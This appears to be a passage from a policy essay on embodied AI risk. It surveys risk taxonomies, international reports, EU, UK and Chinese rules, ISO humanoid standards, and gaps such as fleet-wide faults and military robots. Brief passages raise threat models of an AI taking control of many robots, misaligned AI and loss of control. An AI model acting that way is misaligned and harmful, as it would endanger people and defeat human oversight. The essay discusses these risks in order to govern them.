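Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social risks. Physical risks are deliberate attacks and accidents. Informational risks include home robots recording their owners, and social risks include people becoming attached to robots or being unable to find out who is liable for an injury.

This classification makes it easy to compare the risks with existing laws, but it can hide how large they are. Perlo and colleagues say robots might help someone carry out a coup, but they classify this as "power concentration", an economic risk. A permanent dictatorship with a robot army would be an existential catastrophe, yet their scheme groups it with lost jobs and unequal access to robots. They also deal mainly with civilian robots and say little about autonomous weapons.

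Engineers have a more technical scheme. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, sorts attacks and failures by the stage at which they happen: perception, cognition, planning or interaction. This helps an engineer repair a robot that mistook a person for a box, but it is less useful for judging whether the same mistake will happen in one robot or in 10,000.

### Robots in the main international reports

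The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official scientific summary. More than 100 experts helped to produce it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. It covers *general-purpose AI*, meaning models and systems that can do a variety of tasks.

The report's list of general-purpose AI includes "robotics and navigation systems", with Gemini Robotics and GR00T N1 among the examples. Robots are much less prominent in its chapter on risks, which has headings for criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. None of the headings mentions robots or autonomous weapons.

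One likely reason is that robots were not very capable when the report was written. According to the report, which used evidence published before December 2025, most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do useful robotic tasks such as housework. Robot models could follow a command like "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled place, but they still did badly with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events. The report covers risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", and on this evidence robots were some way behind that frontier. This reason does not apply to armed drones, which can kill people without being able to do household tasks.

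*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda, makes a similar distinction. It treats robotic actions as part of general-purpose AI but excludes driverless cars as narrow AI. It would therefore cover a humanoid robot that runs on a general model but not a fleet of driverless lorries, although the lorries could kill more people.

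The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is also not always clear. AlphaFold is a standard example of narrow AI, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to several tasks in biology. By that reasoning, a model that could drive several kinds of vehicle might also count as general-purpose.

### Laws and standards for machines

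Most rules that deal directly with physical harm treat a robot as a machine, a vehicle or an aircraft. Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain and found that the rules for driverless cars and drones were the most developed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised organisation, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. EU law requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight, even if the drone navigates by itself.

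The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation covers a wider range of robots and will apply from 20 January 2027. It deals with hazards such as unsafe materials, missing emergency stops and people getting trapped inside a machine. It also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and forbids them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule is sensible for a welding arm but much harder to apply to a humanoid sold as able to do almost anything around the house.

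The same robot may also come under the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Perlo and colleagues call the overlap between the two laws confusing. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A manufacturer could obey both laws by keeping the data for a year, though Perlo and colleagues describe the requirements as a contradiction. The Machinery Regulation's requirement that people can correct a machine "at all times" is less clear. A highly autonomous robot might need live supervision, or updates from the manufacturer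 might be enough.

#### The humanoid standard

Technical standards supply much of the detail, including the contact limits for robot arms, but they have not fully covered humanoids at work. A proposal from BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

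The standard that will fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still at the committee stage in June 2026, when national experts comment on the draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American automation trade association A3, said ISO aimed to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover any industrial robot that falls over when it loses power, regardless of how many legs it has.

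The draft standard will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household and military robots, flying robots, road vehicles and any robot whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A humanoid in someone's home would instead come under the standard for service robots, which ISO is also revising. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition of that standard, but in June 2026 ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was still a final draft that would replace the 2014 edition. Another ISO document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at an even earlier stage and is meant to set out what industrial and service robots have in common.

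Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China alone made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to make over 100,000 in the whole year. That is far above the 10,000 a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed for the whole world in 2025. At 100,000 a year, making a million humanoids would take ten years instead of a hundred. A robot army of the size discussed earlier therefore looks less remote, although a humanoid that can dance can't necessarily fight.

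China has also moved faster on rules. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it presented a national system of standards for humanoids, including a section on safety and ethics. In December its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard. The proposal mostly concerns privacy, accountability and emotional dependence. For instance, a robot would have to identify itself as a robot, and its user could turn off its emotional mode with one touch.

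### Laws and company rules for AI models

AI companies have their own documents, often called *frontier safety frameworks*, that set out what they will do if their models become dangerously capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to make some of them law.

The largest AI developers do not seem to track robotic capability in their safety frameworks. Between them, the 2025 versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set thresholds for help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research, but none set a threshold for controlling robots. The companies revise these documents often, so one of them may add such a threshold.

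Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether a robot avoids hurting people when its owner means well. Testing against a capability threshold would instead measure how much damage someone could deliberately do with the model. For example, a company might test whether its model could take over several kinds of robot and direct them together, which is what worries RAND.

The case for leaving robots out, which was reasonable while general models were bad at controlling them, is getting weaker. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a paper on evaluating the capabilities and safety of embodied AI, cites two September 2026 reports that tested GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. OpenAI built that model for general use, and outsiders are already measuring what it can do with a robot arm.

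The new laws on frontier AI follow the same pattern as the company frameworks. California's SB 53, for example, treats a robot disaster as catastrophic only if it involves a very large general-purpose model.

### What falls between them

Robot safety standards mainly cover how a machine might injure the people near it, and frontier-AI rules cover what a large model can do. The most obvious gap between them is a fault that spreads through a whole fleet. For example, a small navigation program could make 1,000 delivery robots swerve into pedestrians on the same afternoon. Each robot might have passed its safety tests, and no frontier model would be involved.

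The gap is narrower for cars. Perlo and colleagues point to an international standard and a UN regulation on the cybersecurity of road vehicles, which should make it harder to hijack a fleet. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the cybersecurity of connected products, is due to apply in full from December 2027. However, these rules mostly address intruders, and a manufacturer can send out a bad update without any intruder.

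Testing can also leave a gap when one company makes the model and another makes the body. The AI company may test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, and the robot maker may test the brakes and the emergency stop. Someone still has to test what the model does with that particular body, and the results may change with every update. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect the laboratories that now check materials and locks to do this. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, but note that governments have not settled which regulator would be responsible.

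The Singapore Consensus's companion volume on AI agents has principles that would suit robots well. One is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires. RAND's proposal for narrow robot controllers applies much the same idea. Another principle is *interruptibility*, which is harder to achieve for a humanoid than for a chatbot because of the falls described earlier.

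Armed robots are the largest omission. The AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and ISO's humanoid draft excludes military robots. The UN talks were supposed to deal with armed robots but have not yet produced binding rules. Export controls are a partial exception. From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots, because they can also do military jobs such as reconnaissance. This treats an ordinary robot as a possible weapon, which most safety rules do not. But it only restricts who can buy the robots from China, not how China or anyone else uses their own.

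### Whether one risk distracts from the other

People on each side have accused the other of drawing attention away from the real danger. The best-known complaint, which was about superintelligence, followed a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause in training the most powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Someone could make a similar complaint about robots, because piloted drones kill soldiers every day and factory robots crush workers while people debate whether an AI will take over the world.

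Turchin and Denkenberger make a milder version of this complaint. They call some AI risks "orphaned", meaning that researchers once wrote about them and then stopped, sometimes only because another risk had become more fashionable. They list the risks of early AI among those that deserve more attention.

There is some evidence that concern about emerging risks distracts from other harms. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on emerging risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reply that a new UN scientific panel will consider the broader concerns. Robots also have a small place in the report, but their poor performance explains this at least as well as distraction does.

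Experiments on public opinion do not support the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about what people think after reading a headline, but weaker evidence about governments and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two risks.

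The opposite complaint is that killer robots distract from superintelligence. Ord's remark about Hollywood is one example. FLI has itself called it a myth that robots are the main concern, arguing that a misaligned AI would need only an internet connection to do harm. Critics worry that people who picture the Terminator will laugh at the danger, expect to see it coming, or conclude that an AI without a body is safe.

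This is a fair criticism of the imagery, but not a good reason to neglect the weapons. FLI has both funded *Slaughterbots* and warned about superintelligence. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who both defended the film, also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which has a section on loss of control. Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons are an early test of whether countries can avoid an AI arms race and agree on rules. If so, work on autonomous weapons is also practice for managing superintelligence. The results of the UN talks are not encouraging, and governments that cannot agree about small drones would probably find it harder to agree about superintelligence.

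Robotics researchers have also begun to consider the larger risks. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), which cites Hendrycks and colleagues' overview, argues that a robot's safety must keep pace with its abilities and that developers cannot wait until they have built the robot to address safety. Researchers who worry about superintelligence say much the same about AI in general.

Some measures, such as secure updates and reliable ways to stop a fleet, would help with both problems. They would protect people from a careless manufacturer, a human hijacker or an AI that tried to take control of many robots. Researchers still have to choose between the two problems because money and time are limited, and someone who spends a year studying how to keep humanoid robots from falling can't spend that year on deceptive AI.

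There may also be a conflict over timing. Turchin and Denkenberger think a narrow-AI virus becomes more dangerous if superintelligence arrives late, because dangerous hardware will have had longer to spread. They also think a well-controlled superintelligence might be the best protection against other new weapons, so a long delay could increase those risks. This is not a strong argument for hurrying, since a superintelligence that nobody could control might be worse than any of those weapons. But people who want to delay superintelligence have an extra reason to care about robots, because others would have more time to build and misuse them.
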